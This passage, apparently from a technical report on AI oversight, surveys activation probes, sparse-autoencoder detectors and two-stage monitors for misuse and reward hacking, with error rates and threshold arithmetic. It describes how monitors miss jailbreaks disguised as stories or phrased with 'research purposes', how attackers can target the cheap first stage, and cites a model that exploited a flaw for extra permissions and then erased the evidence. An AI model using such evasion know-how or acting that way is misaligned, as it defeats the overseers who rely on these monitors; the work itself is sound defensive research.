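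- The *attention probe* computes the attention-weighted score with several pairs of vectors $q$ and $v$, called heads, and adds up the results.
- The *MultiMax probe* lets each head $j$ take its score from the single highest-scoring position, $\sum_j \max_t\, (v_j \cdot y_t)$, so ordinary text can't dilute it.
- The *rolling attention probe* computes the attention-weighted score within each window of ten positions and takes the highest window. The researchers selected this design for most of their further tests.

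AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, was also used to search for new probe designs. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and produced variants of MultiMax, which it had not been given. Its final probe did about as well as the rolling attention probe.

The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. They set its threshold to minimize a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The table gives error rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified each prompt from its text.

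| Test set | Linear probe, mean | Attention probe | Rolling attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | | |
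| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear and attention probes worked reasonably well on short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones, as expected from dilution. With long prompts in its training data, the attention probe missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training took 22 times as much compute. The rolling design achieved nearly the same improvement without long training prompts.

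Taking the maximum without a window catches long attacks but raises too many false alarms. A MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts, and a version with twice as many heads flagged 82%. With a million positions, a probe has many chances to score a harmless token highly. The linear probe with a moving average used $\alpha = 0.5$, which smooths very little, and it also flagged many harmless inputs, including 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless security conversations.

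The rolling attention probe caught nearly all publicly known *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised attack requests as parts of a story, the probe missed 42% of them, about twice as many as Flash did. The researchers checked that Gemini's answers to these requests were still harmful, so the probe was missing real attacks. They say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

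Across all test sets, the weighted error was 2.64% for the rolling attention probe, 2.04% for Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. The error bars are wide, so the ranking of the first three is uncertain. Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language models. Sending a small share of uncertain prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone.

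The probe roughly matches a capable language model, which is a strong result, but it is not accurate enough to block users by itself. At a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, a service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day would wrongly flag about 7,000 of them. Weighting false alarms even more heavily lowered the rate to 0.2% but roughly doubled the share of short attacks missed, to 17%.

The elaborate designs help most when live traffic differs from the training data. The researchers also tested their probes with the open model Gemma-2 9B on twelve academatic datasets whose training and test examples were alike. The median AUC was 0.975 for the attention probe and 0.944 for a plain logistic regression, a much smaller gap than on long attacks. An operator should therefore collect test sets that resemble future traffic, including very long conversations, before choosing a design.

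These experiments cover only what users send. The researchers did not test whether a probe could flag a reply partway through.

### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

Replies are harder to train on because a label usually applies to an entire exchange, but a live monitor has to score the exchange before it is complete. Suppose two exchanges have the same innocent opening and only one later turns harmful. The opening's activations are labeled positive in one exchange and negative in the other, so standard training would push the probe's score for the opening toward 0.5, when it should be close to 0 in both.

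Cunningham and colleagues solved this in two steps. During training, they averaged the raw scores over the last 16 positions to get a smoothed score $\bar z_t$. They then gave each position a weight that grows steeply with this score:

$$\omega_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \sum_t \omega_t \cdot \text{cross-entropy}_t$$

The constant $\tau$, set to 1, controls how steep the weighting is. At this value, a position with a smoothed score of −5 gets about 1/3000 of the weight of one with a score of 3. In an exchange that turns harmful, the harmless opening therefore hardly affects the loss, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring it as harmless. In an exchange that stays harmless, most of the weight falls on the highest-scoring positions, which are the ones that would cause a false alarm.

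At run time they replaced the 16-position average with a moving average to avoid storing past scores. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused only 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. At these thresholds, about 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. The probe did better than a small language-model classifier and almost as well as one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing either the smoothing or the weighting made it worse.

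The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers. The attacks came from a stored collection, so the attackers could not learn what the probe reacts to.

### Using sparse autoencoder features as detectors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a way to monitor many properties at once. Its encoder computes how active each entry of the dictionary, or *feature*, is at a position:

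$$a = f(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ works like the weights of a probe, and the function $f$ sets small values to zero, so only a few features remain active. The decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the features, is needed for training but not for detection.

With 131,072 features and activations of 8,192 numbers, the encoder takes about 1.5% of the compute of a 70-billion-parameter target. Its weights occupy about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Most operators could run such an encoder on one layer, but running one on each of 80 layers would take more compute than the target.

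An operator can train a classifier on the feature values, much as with a probe on the raw activation, or read the features directly, which requires a label for each one. A language model can write these labels in advance by reading the texts on which each feature is most active. If it reads 20 snippets of 50 tokens per feature, it reads about 131 million tokens to label the whole dictionary. If each label is ten tokens long, it writes 1.3 million tokens. A verbalizer that writes 130 tokens per explanation would write that much after only 10,000 positions.

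Once the labels exist, the live monitor can find the most active features at a position and look up their labels in a table, without generating any text. The output might be a list such as "embedded instructions", "film criticism" and "commands to an assistant". A reviewer can read this immediately, and software can search it for particular labels.

Monitoring only a fixed list of features can reduce the compute much further. In some SAEs, each feature is active whenever its value exceeds its own threshold, so the monitor can compute only the features on its list, and 100 features take no more compute than 100 probes. Other SAEs keep a fixed number of the most active features at each position, so the monitor has to compute every feature to find out which ones are kept.

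The detector is more efficient but gives less detail, because a list of labels doesn't describe how the concepts relate. "Deception" and "fiction" might both be active because the model is writing a story about a liar or because it is presenting an invented story as fact. The labels can also be misleading, since a feature's most active examples may have a clear theme that its weaker activity doesn't share, and a live monitor will often encounter weak activity. Before using a feature in a detector, an operator should therefore check it on ordinary traffic at the activity levels that would trigger the detector.

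### A detector for reward hacking during generation

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built an SAE-based detector for reward hacking. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B). They trained a control version on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit how a task is graded.

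The detector reads the last four layers. For each layer, an SAE with 8,000 features encodes the activation, principal component analysis compresses the feature values, and a logistic regression turns them into a probability of reward hacking. The detector averages these probabilities over all tokens in the answer or in the written reasoning, then over the four layers, and reports reward hacking if the result is at least 0.5. For Llama, the four SAE encoders would take about 1.6% of the target's compute.

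Wilhelm and colleagues trained the detector only on activations from the control version and the fully reward-hacking version. They then tested it on versions whose fine-tuning data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacking, which it had never seen. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a hack, and the *F1 score* measures how well the detector agreed with it. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the detector's alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of hacks that it finds:

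$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The results for models that answered directly, without written reasoning, were as follows:

| Reward hacking in the fine-tuning data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

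The detector evidently generalizes to new mixtures of the same two datasets. Its average score also rose with the share of reward-hacking data, though the increase leveled off for Qwen. This is encouraging for operators who want to know whether a fine-tuned model has learned to reward hack.

These results are weaker evidence that the detector recognizes individual hacks. Its training labels record which version of the model produced an activation, and fine-tuning on a different dataset can change activations in many ways unrelated to cheating. High F1 scores don't rule this problem out, because Wilhelm and colleagues calculated them separately for each version. If GPT-4o judged 90% of a version's answers to be hacks, a detector that always reported a hack would have an F1 of about 0.95. A more convincing test would compare honest and cheating answers from the same version.

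The signal's timing also differed between models. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the detector's scores for Llama were highest near the start and then declined, while those for Qwen rose toward the end. Falcon's scores rose late when its fine-tuning data contained little reward hacking and were more even when it contained a lot. A detector that used only the first 64 tokens would therefore suit Llama better than Qwen. The published version averages over the complete answer or reasoning, so it produces a result only when that text is finished. To stop a reply earlier, an operator would need a running average and a threshold tested on partial text.

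Such a threshold would also depend on how the model is prompted. For the Llama and Falcon versions with 5% or 10% reward-hacking data, asking for written reasoning rather than direct answers tended to raise the detector's scores. The control versions' scores stayed low either way.

### What developers say about live use

Google DeepMind drew on its findings for its live probes against cyberattack misuse of Gemini, but the published error rates come from the test sets described above, not from that deployment.

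Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens all exchanges and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Anthropic ran it on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries. On Claude Opus 4 traffic, Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the compute. Anthropic calls the month-long run a *shadow deployment*, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on its verdicts, so users may not have experienced any refusals from it.

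Later accounts describe probes as part of Anthropic's regular safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was deploying probes that monitor the model's internal activity as it generates responses, to flag potential misuse. Cyber Security News reported that Anthropic had six new probes for cybersecurity and might block malicious traffic in real time. *Section 3*, an independent summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes that monitor three categories of cyber use. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, says that the safeguards for Claude Opus 5 include a probe that screens the activations on all traffic and sends flagged conversations to a language-model classifier.

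These examples show that running probes on the full traffic of a large commercial model is practical. All of these probes look for misuse by users, for which a developer can write or collect thousands of labeled examples. Real examples of a model deceiving its operator are much harder to obtain, so a probe for deception may not work as well.

### What a probe leaves out

A probe detects only what its training data was labeled for. A probe trained to detect cyberattack requests will not flag a planted instruction or a model that is inventing data, even if the activations clearly represent either one.

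The probe may detect something other than what the operator intended. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of activation monitors for AI agents, points out that a monitor can have an AUC of 0.998 without identifying malicious content. For example, if all the attacks in a dataset arrive through one tool and all the harmless texts through another, a probe can separate them perfectly by recognizing the tool. It would fail as soon as an attacker used a different tool. Testing the probe on attacks and harmless text with the same format and source can reveal such shortcuts. The operator also has to repeat the tests after each update to the target model, because the update can change the activations the probe was fitted to.

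When a probe triggers, its output is a number. A reviewer cannot tell from a score of 0.97 whether the user asked for malware, quoted a news report about malware or pasted a security textbook into the conversation. The position scores can help by showing where the total came from. In a 10,000-token transcript, a rolling window might narrow this to ten tokens in the middle of a tool's output. The reviewer still has to work out what the model was representing there.

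## Setting the alarm threshold and explaining only what is flagged

A verbalizer can describe what the model was representing in a suspicious passage, and this takes a manageable amount of compute if a detector first narrows the traffic to a few conversations. In such a *two-stage monitor*, the detector scores every conversation, and the monitor *escalates* those that pass a threshold to a slower, more resource-intensive check. This check may be a language-model classifier that reads the text, a verbalizer with a judge, or a person. Conversations below the threshold get no further examination.

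### How many alarms are real

Suppose a service handles a million conversations of 2,000 tokens each, and 100 of them are harmful. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the harmful conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its 10,089 alarms are correct.

This share is the detector's precision. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of whether language-model judges can detect hidden intentions in other models, calculates it from the recall $R$, the false-alarm rate $F$ and the *prevalence* $\pi$, the share of cases that are harmful:

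$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,\pi}{R\,\pi + F\,(1-\pi)}$$

In most test sets, about half the examples are harmful, which makes precision look far better than it would be on live traffic. In that study, GPT-4.1 had 82% precision and 99% recall on one category when half the cases were positive. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 22%, so if 5% of cases were positive, precision would be about 19%.

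A detector's measured precision also depends on the harmless cases in the test set. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with an AUC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. With a mixture of the two, and attacks making up 0.1% of cases, its precision was 0.4%.

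A second stage can remove most of the false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) sets out the arithmetic using the *likelihood ratio*, $\Lambda = R/F$, which is 90 for the example's detector. If the two stages make independent errors, their ratios multiply:

$$\text{odds that an alarm is real} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \Lambda_1 \times \Lambda_2$$

Suppose the second stage also has 90% recall and 1% false alarms. It would keep 81 of the 90 harmful conversations and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so about 45% of the final alarms would be real.

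Independence between the two stages' errors is a strong assumption. If the second stage makes the same mistakes as the first, it removes few false alarms. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same model often fail on the same inputs. Pairing a probe with a classifier that reads text may help. In tests of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues found that scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated between a probe and a text classifier than between two text classifiers.

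### The 2025 study of high-stakes interactions

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested a two-stage monitor that combined probes with language models. It was meant to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Most of these conversations are legitimate, so a flag is a reason to look more closely rather than to refuse.

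The researchers trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, using examples written by GPT-4o. Its early examples relied too heavily on particular words, so they had it invent situations and then write requests for each one in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also used a classifier based on word counts to remove examples whose label could be guessed from a few words. The test data came from six other collections, including medical notes, doctor–patient dialogues, tool use and attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labeled these too, and the researchers confirmed a sample of the labels by hand. Half of each test set was high-stakes.

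The attention probe had an average AUC above 0.91. It did better than language models with 1 billion parameters and about as well as models with 8 to 12 billion, using roughly a millionth of the compute. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, which the researchers prompted without further training, had the highest AUCs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe found 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model found 55%. In the running example, a detector with 43% recall would find 43 of the 100 harmful conversations instead of 90.

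McKenzie and colleagues combined the two methods by sending the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaging the two scores. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the same AUC as running that model on all of them. For a 70-billion-parameter target, this reduces the second stage's overhead from about 11% to under 5%. Most combinations did better than either method alone. The prompted Llama-3.3-70B was an exception, but combining it with the probe came close to its accuracy with much less compute.

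Choosing cases near the median score makes sense when half the cases are positive, because the probe is then least certain near the median. In live traffic with one harmful conversation in 10,000, the conversations near the median are almost all harmless, so a live monitor should escalate the conversations with the highest scores.

Particular words could push the probe's score too high or too low. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Ethical-sounding language lowered the score of a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering", and humor sometimes hid a serious request. A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a travel itinerary. A prompt about a signal jammer scored as low-stakes because the probe gave more weight to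 "research" and "purposes" than to "jammer", which scored as high-stakes.

A second stage can correct the "emergency" error because the probe escalates that conversation, but the jammer request never reaches it. Training on examples from the service itself may reduce both kinds of error. Adding 32 such examples noticeably improved the probes, and with more examples the probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

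An expensive second check is not always better than the probe. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, used four of the same datasets and found a harmless note about a wrist scan that the probe rated correctly and a 27-billion-parameter model got wrong. The probe also confidently missed a conversation about damaging someone's car, which the larger model caught. Pona and colleagues therefore trained another probe to predict how much the second check would improve the verdict:

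$$v = P_{\text{second check}}(\text{correct label}) - P_{\text{probe}}(\text{correct label})$$

Using this prediction, rather than the first probe's uncertainty, to choose which 35% of cases to escalate raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The gain was 6.6 points when the second check was a weak 1-billion-parameter model, partly because the method did not escalate cases where that model was likely to make the result worse. A live monitor can apply this rule to each conversation as it arrives, whereas choosing the cases nearest the median requires a whole batch. But half the cases in these datasets were also high-stakes, so the gain on live traffic is unknown.

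### From reused activations to a production system

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons without running a large separate classifier. One is a probe on the target's activations. The other is a copy of the target with only its last layers retrained, which can reuse the target's computation up to those layers.

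Retraining a single layer worked about as well as a separate classifier with a quarter of the target's compute. A probe with a moving average did about as well as a classifier with 2%. The researchers then used these methods to screen prompts for a classifier as large as the target. They calculated the total as

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_1 + f_2\, C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the compute of the two stages and $f_2$ is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second. The best combinations reduced compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. These savings are approximate, because Anthropic keeps the target's architecture secret and the researchers used illustrative figures for some of the costs.

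*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 successor, measured the change from one system to the next. The table gives compute relative to Anthropic's earlier safeguard. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative compute | Refusals on live traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
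| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

In the third system, the small classifier ran on all traffic and used about 77% of the system's compute, though it was a third the size of the larger one. Replacing it with a probe removed nearly all of that compute. Anthropic puts the overhead of its first-generation classifiers at 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which fits its estimate of roughly 1% for the new system.

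In the month-long run on live traffic, the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe escalated. The final score combined the probe's score, with a weight of 0.55, and the classifier's, with a weight of 0.45. In about 198,000 attempts to break the system, testers found one high-risk vulnerability.

Anthropic's second stage is a classifier that reads text. Replacing it with a verbalizer would show what the model was representing, which the text may not reveal. Bazzani and Mossing cite an audit in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw to gain extra permissions and then removed the evidence. Explanations of its activations described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection.

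### What the whole system would cost

The overhead of explaining only flagged conversations is the earlier formula multiplied by the share of tokens in those conversations, $\varphi$. Leaving out the uncached prompt, and reading one layer, it is

$$\text{overhead} = \varphi \times f \times r \times L$$

In the running example, $\varphi$ is about 1%. Explaining 5% of the positions in each flagged conversation takes 100 explanations, or about 1 million in all. These explanations average 130 tokens, so the verbalizer writes 131 million tokens, while the target processes 2 billion. The table includes two further savings and compares the result with explaining 5% of positions in every conversation.

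| Design | Flagged conversations only | All conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 130-token explanations, full-sized verbalizer | 6.6% of the target's compute | 6.5 times the target's compute |
| Explanations 40% shorter | 3.9% | 3.9 times |
| Verbalizer a tenth of the size as well | 0.39% | 0.39 times |

The detector adds almost nothing to these totals. Explaining only the flagged conversations would not reduce compute enough, because writing a 130-token explanation for every position in them would still take 1.3 times the target's compute.

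Only some of these factors come from measurements:

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| Detector | 90% recall, 1% false alarms | Assumed; McKenzie and colleagues measured 43% recall at 1% |
| Positions explained | 5% | Tested on collections with median lengths of 74 to 264 tokens, not 2,000 |
| Explanation length | 130 tokens | Measured average for the released open-model verbalizers |
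| Shorter explanations | 40% fewer tokens | Measured in a short training run on one 8-billion-parameter model |
| Verbalizer size | A tenth of the target's | Assumed; the closest tests used 0.12 for answering questions and 0.21 for an NLA |

The combination of a smaller verbalizer and shorter explanations is untested. A smaller verbalizer might need more words to convey the same information, or lose more accuracy when its explanations are kept short.

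The judge also adds to the overhead. If it is a tenth of the target's size and reads each 78-token explanation with a 50-token question, it uses more compute than the small verbalizer. Adding the judge and 15 uncached prompt tokens per explanation raises the overhead from 0.39% to about 1.1%. Giving the judge all 100 explanations from a conversation at once would eliminate most of the question tokens.

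The judge also needs a rule for combining its verdicts. If 1% of explanations are misleading and the errors are independent, about 63% of harmless conversations would have at least one misleading explanation among their 100. If one were enough to confirm an alarm, about 6,300 of the 9,999 false alarms would remain. Requiring five would leave about 30, but it would miss a harmful conversation in which fewer than five explanations mention the problem.

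A text classifier as large as the target could read all the flagged conversations for 1% of the target's compute, so an operator could put one between the detector and the verbalizer. If it forwarded the 181 conversations calculated above, explaining 5% of their positions with a full-sized verbalizer would add 0.12%. This suits misuse that is visible in the text, but it would be a mistake for hidden deception, because the classifier would tend to clear conversations in which the activations reveal something that the text does not.

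### Choosing the threshold

A practical way to set the threshold is to work backward from what the last stage can handle. If a person needs five minutes per conversation, reading all 10,089 flagged conversations would take about 840 hours. If the million conversations arrive in one day, the service would need 105 reviewers working eight hours. Two reviewers could read 192 conversations a day, just enough for the 181 that remain after the second stage. Without a second stage, two reviewers could keep up only if the detector flagged no more than about 0.02% of the traffic, and its recall would almost certainly fall well below 90%.

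Compute sets a separate limit. For a budget $B$, the share of traffic that the detector may flag is

$$\varphi = \frac{B}{f \times r \times L}$$

With a budget of 1%, the detector can flag about 1,500 of the million conversations if full-sized explanations cover 5% of positions. It could flag about 25,600 with the shorter explanations and the small verbalizer. Explanations that use less compute therefore help even an operator who is already within budget, who can lower the threshold and catch more harmful conversations.

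Once the operator knows what share of traffic it can explain, it can set the threshold from a large sample of recent traffic without labels, as when choosing positions. But measuring recall at that threshold requires known harmful examples, preferably sorted by type, because a good average can hide a type that the detector always misses.

A monitor still needs this test even if its AUC is high. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a monitor that combined a probe with text features had an AUC of 0.957 on high-stakes inputs. It flagged only 64% of the positive cases at a threshold intended to allow 5% false alarms, and 74% at one intended to allow 10%. Another monitor, for hijacked agents, had an AUC of 0.922 but flagged none of the 38 positive cases at its 5% threshold.

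A small calibration sample can also give a threshold that looks safer than it is. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ harmless conversations. To be confident at level $1-\delta$ that no more than a share $\alpha$ of future harmless conversations will exceed it, the sample must satisfy

$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

For 95% confidence, this gives 59 conversations for a false-alarm rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The conversations must be independent, so thousands of tokens from a few of them are not enough. A larger sample allows a lower threshold with the same confidence.

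Pona and colleagues measured how often a threshold fails without such a margin. They required the two-stage system to be right at least 80% of the time. A threshold chosen only to meet this target on the calibration data missed it on new data in 43.6% of 500 trials. Adding a statistical test reduced failures to 5.6%, but the system then escalated 45% of cases on average instead of 21%, and in a third of the trials no threshold passed the test.

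Even a statistically sound threshold is reliable only for traffic similar to the calibration sample. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* set thresholds for a 10% false alarm rate on agents that had read injected instructions, but the actual rates in the test were 18.7% and 20.0%. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of prompts from one public chat collection, and the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from another. In the running example, a shift of this size would produce 20,000 to 36,000 alarms, and the compute for explanations would rise in proportion. An operator should track the share of conversations flagged each day and recalibrate when it changes.

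More elaborate rules may be unnecessary. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared several statistical methods for live monitoring and found a single calibrated threshold simple and effective. It also notes that the quality of the signal still limits how well a calibrated monitor can work.

### Matching the action to the delay

The detector's score is ready almost immediately, while an explanation takes about a second and a person's review may take hours. An operator can therefore have the detector trigger mild, reversible actions and reserve severe ones until after the explanation or the person's review.

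| Action | Time available for the next check | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log the conversation for review | Hours or days | Wasted review time |
| Slow the reply or the agent down | Seconds to minutes | A slower answer |
| Hold the next text or tool call | Seconds in a chat, perhaps minutes for an agent | A visible pause |
| Stop the conversation | None, because the action is final | A refused request or lost work |

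If the detector alone stopped conversations in the running example, it would end 111 harmless ones for every harmful one. If it only paused them, the 9,999 harmless users would wait a little over a second, because the verbalizer can write all 100 explanations in parallel in about 0.8 seconds and the judge then needs a moment to read them.

If the example's alarms were spread evenly over a day, there would be seven a minute, which would keep about nine verbalizer streams busy on average. But explaining a single alarm in 0.8 seconds takes 100 streams at once. With only nine, it would take about nine seconds, and further alarms would have to wait. An operator who wants to pause flagged conversations until they are explained must therefore buy capacity for busy moments rather than for the average.

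For an agent, the best time to hold is just before an action it cannot undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It can keep reading and planning while the check runs. Logging is enough when the operator wants to find a recurring fault in the model or ban an account, because neither requires interrupting that conversation.

Blocking directly on a probe's output can be reasonable if the probe's false-alarm rate is very low or the alternative is worse. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) tested such blocking as a remedy for the loss of safety that further training can cause in a model. Blocking reduced the loss but slightly increased refusals of harmless requests.

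An operator can also set several thresholds on the same score. Crossing a low threshold might start logging, crossing a middle one might run the verbalizer and hold the next tool call, and crossing a very high one might stop the agent until a person has reviewed its activity. The operator has to measure the false-alarm rate at each threshold separately, because the rate at one is a poor guide to the rate at another.

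### Why the second stage cannot recover a miss

The ten harmful conversations that the detector misses in the running example never reach the verbalizer, so the system's recall cannot exceed the detector's 90%. Any harmful conversations that the second stage misses lower it further.

*Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this effect in a system that screens web requests for attacks. A strong classifier by itself escalated 99% of the attacks in one family that was absent from its training data. The researchers then put a model that needed less compute in front of it, to forward only the 20% of requests it ranked most suspicious. When that first model was a simple one based on short character or word sequences, the combined system escalated only 19% of the same attacks. With a small language model instead, it escalated 79%.

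Lowering the threshold helps only if the missed cases score higher than ordinary traffic. In the same study, a first stage of fixed rules gave 80% of one type of attack a score of zero, the same score it gave most harmless requests, so no useful threshold could have separated those attacks from the harmless requests.

Attackers can also target the detector itself. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who gets the weak first model to rate a prompt as clearly harmless also avoids the stronger model. The wording tricks that lowered the scores in the high-stakes study, such as claiming a research purpose, don't require access to the model.

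Running several different detectors and escalating a conversation when any of them triggers can catch some cases that a single detector would miss. But ten detectors with a 1% false-alarm rate each could flag up to 10% of harmless traffic, so the operator would have to raise their thresholds or run more second checks.

### Auditing a random sample of unflagged traffic

The operator can't tell from the number of alarms how many harmful conversations the detector misses. To estimate this, the operator can also run the second stage on a small random sample of unflagged conversations. Explaining 5% of the positions in 1,000 of them, at 130 tokens per explanation, would add about 0.65% to the target's compute. A person or a text classifier should also review at least part of the sample, in case the verbalizer and the detector miss the same kinds of harm.

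A sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations is good at revealing large failures but poor at measuring rare misses. If the detector overlooked a new problem in 0.5% of conversations, the sample would contain about five cases on average and would have over a 99% chance of containing at least one. In the running example, only ten of the 989,911 unflagged conversations are misses, so the sample has only about a 1% chance of including any of them.

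If a careful check of 1,000 random unflagged conversations finds no misses, the operator can be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of all unflagged conversations are harmful. This follows from the formula for calibration samples, with $\alpha$ now standing for the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful. In the running example, there could still be as many as 3,000 misses. To show with the same confidence that there are fewer than 100, the operator would need to check about 30,000 conversations and find no misses.

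The operator can use the same effort better by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. Suppose the audit covers 500 of the 10,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores and 500 of the remaining 980,000 or so. To keep the estimate unbiased, the operator counts each miss found in the first group as 20 and each one in the second as about 1,960. The second group is still necessary because harmful conversations with very low scores would appear only there.

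A person should confirm every apparent miss. If the second stage wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, it will report about ten misses in a random sample of 1,000 even if the first stage missed nothing. Scaling those ten errors up to all the unflagged traffic would give a false estimate of 9,900 missed conversations.

Planted test cases can measure recall more efficiently. The operator runs 100 known harmful conversations through the live system and counts how many it flags. If it flags 90, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points. But this test covers only the kinds of harm that the operator thought to plant, so the random audit is still needed.

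## Checking an explanation before acting on it

In the running example, 9,999 of the 10,089 flagged conversations are harmless, and the operator relies on explanations to pick out the other 90. An operator who believes a false explanation can interrupt an innocent user's work or clear a conversation that deserved a closer look. NLAs often *confabulate*, meaning they produce fluent claims that are not true of the transcript or the activation.

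### How often explanations are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation on claims about the input text, because a judge can check those against the text. They had the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 explain activations from ordinary documents. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then split each explanation into claims and judged each one. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about particulars. For a text about Korean historical records, the explanation identified the subject but mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source that does not appear in the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that this NLA's claims were accurate 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

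One likely reason is that the activation often doesn't contain the details. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained probes on the activations that a released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B reads. The probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. The warm start trains the verbalizer to include specific examples from the text, so it probably invents some when the activation contains only a topic.

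Open-model NLAs do worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model label each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the source text. The table gives their results for Anthropic's four released NLAs. The last column shows how often another judge, given only the explanation, correctly answered questions about the text's topic, tone, tense and similar properties.

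| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation taken up by such claims | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

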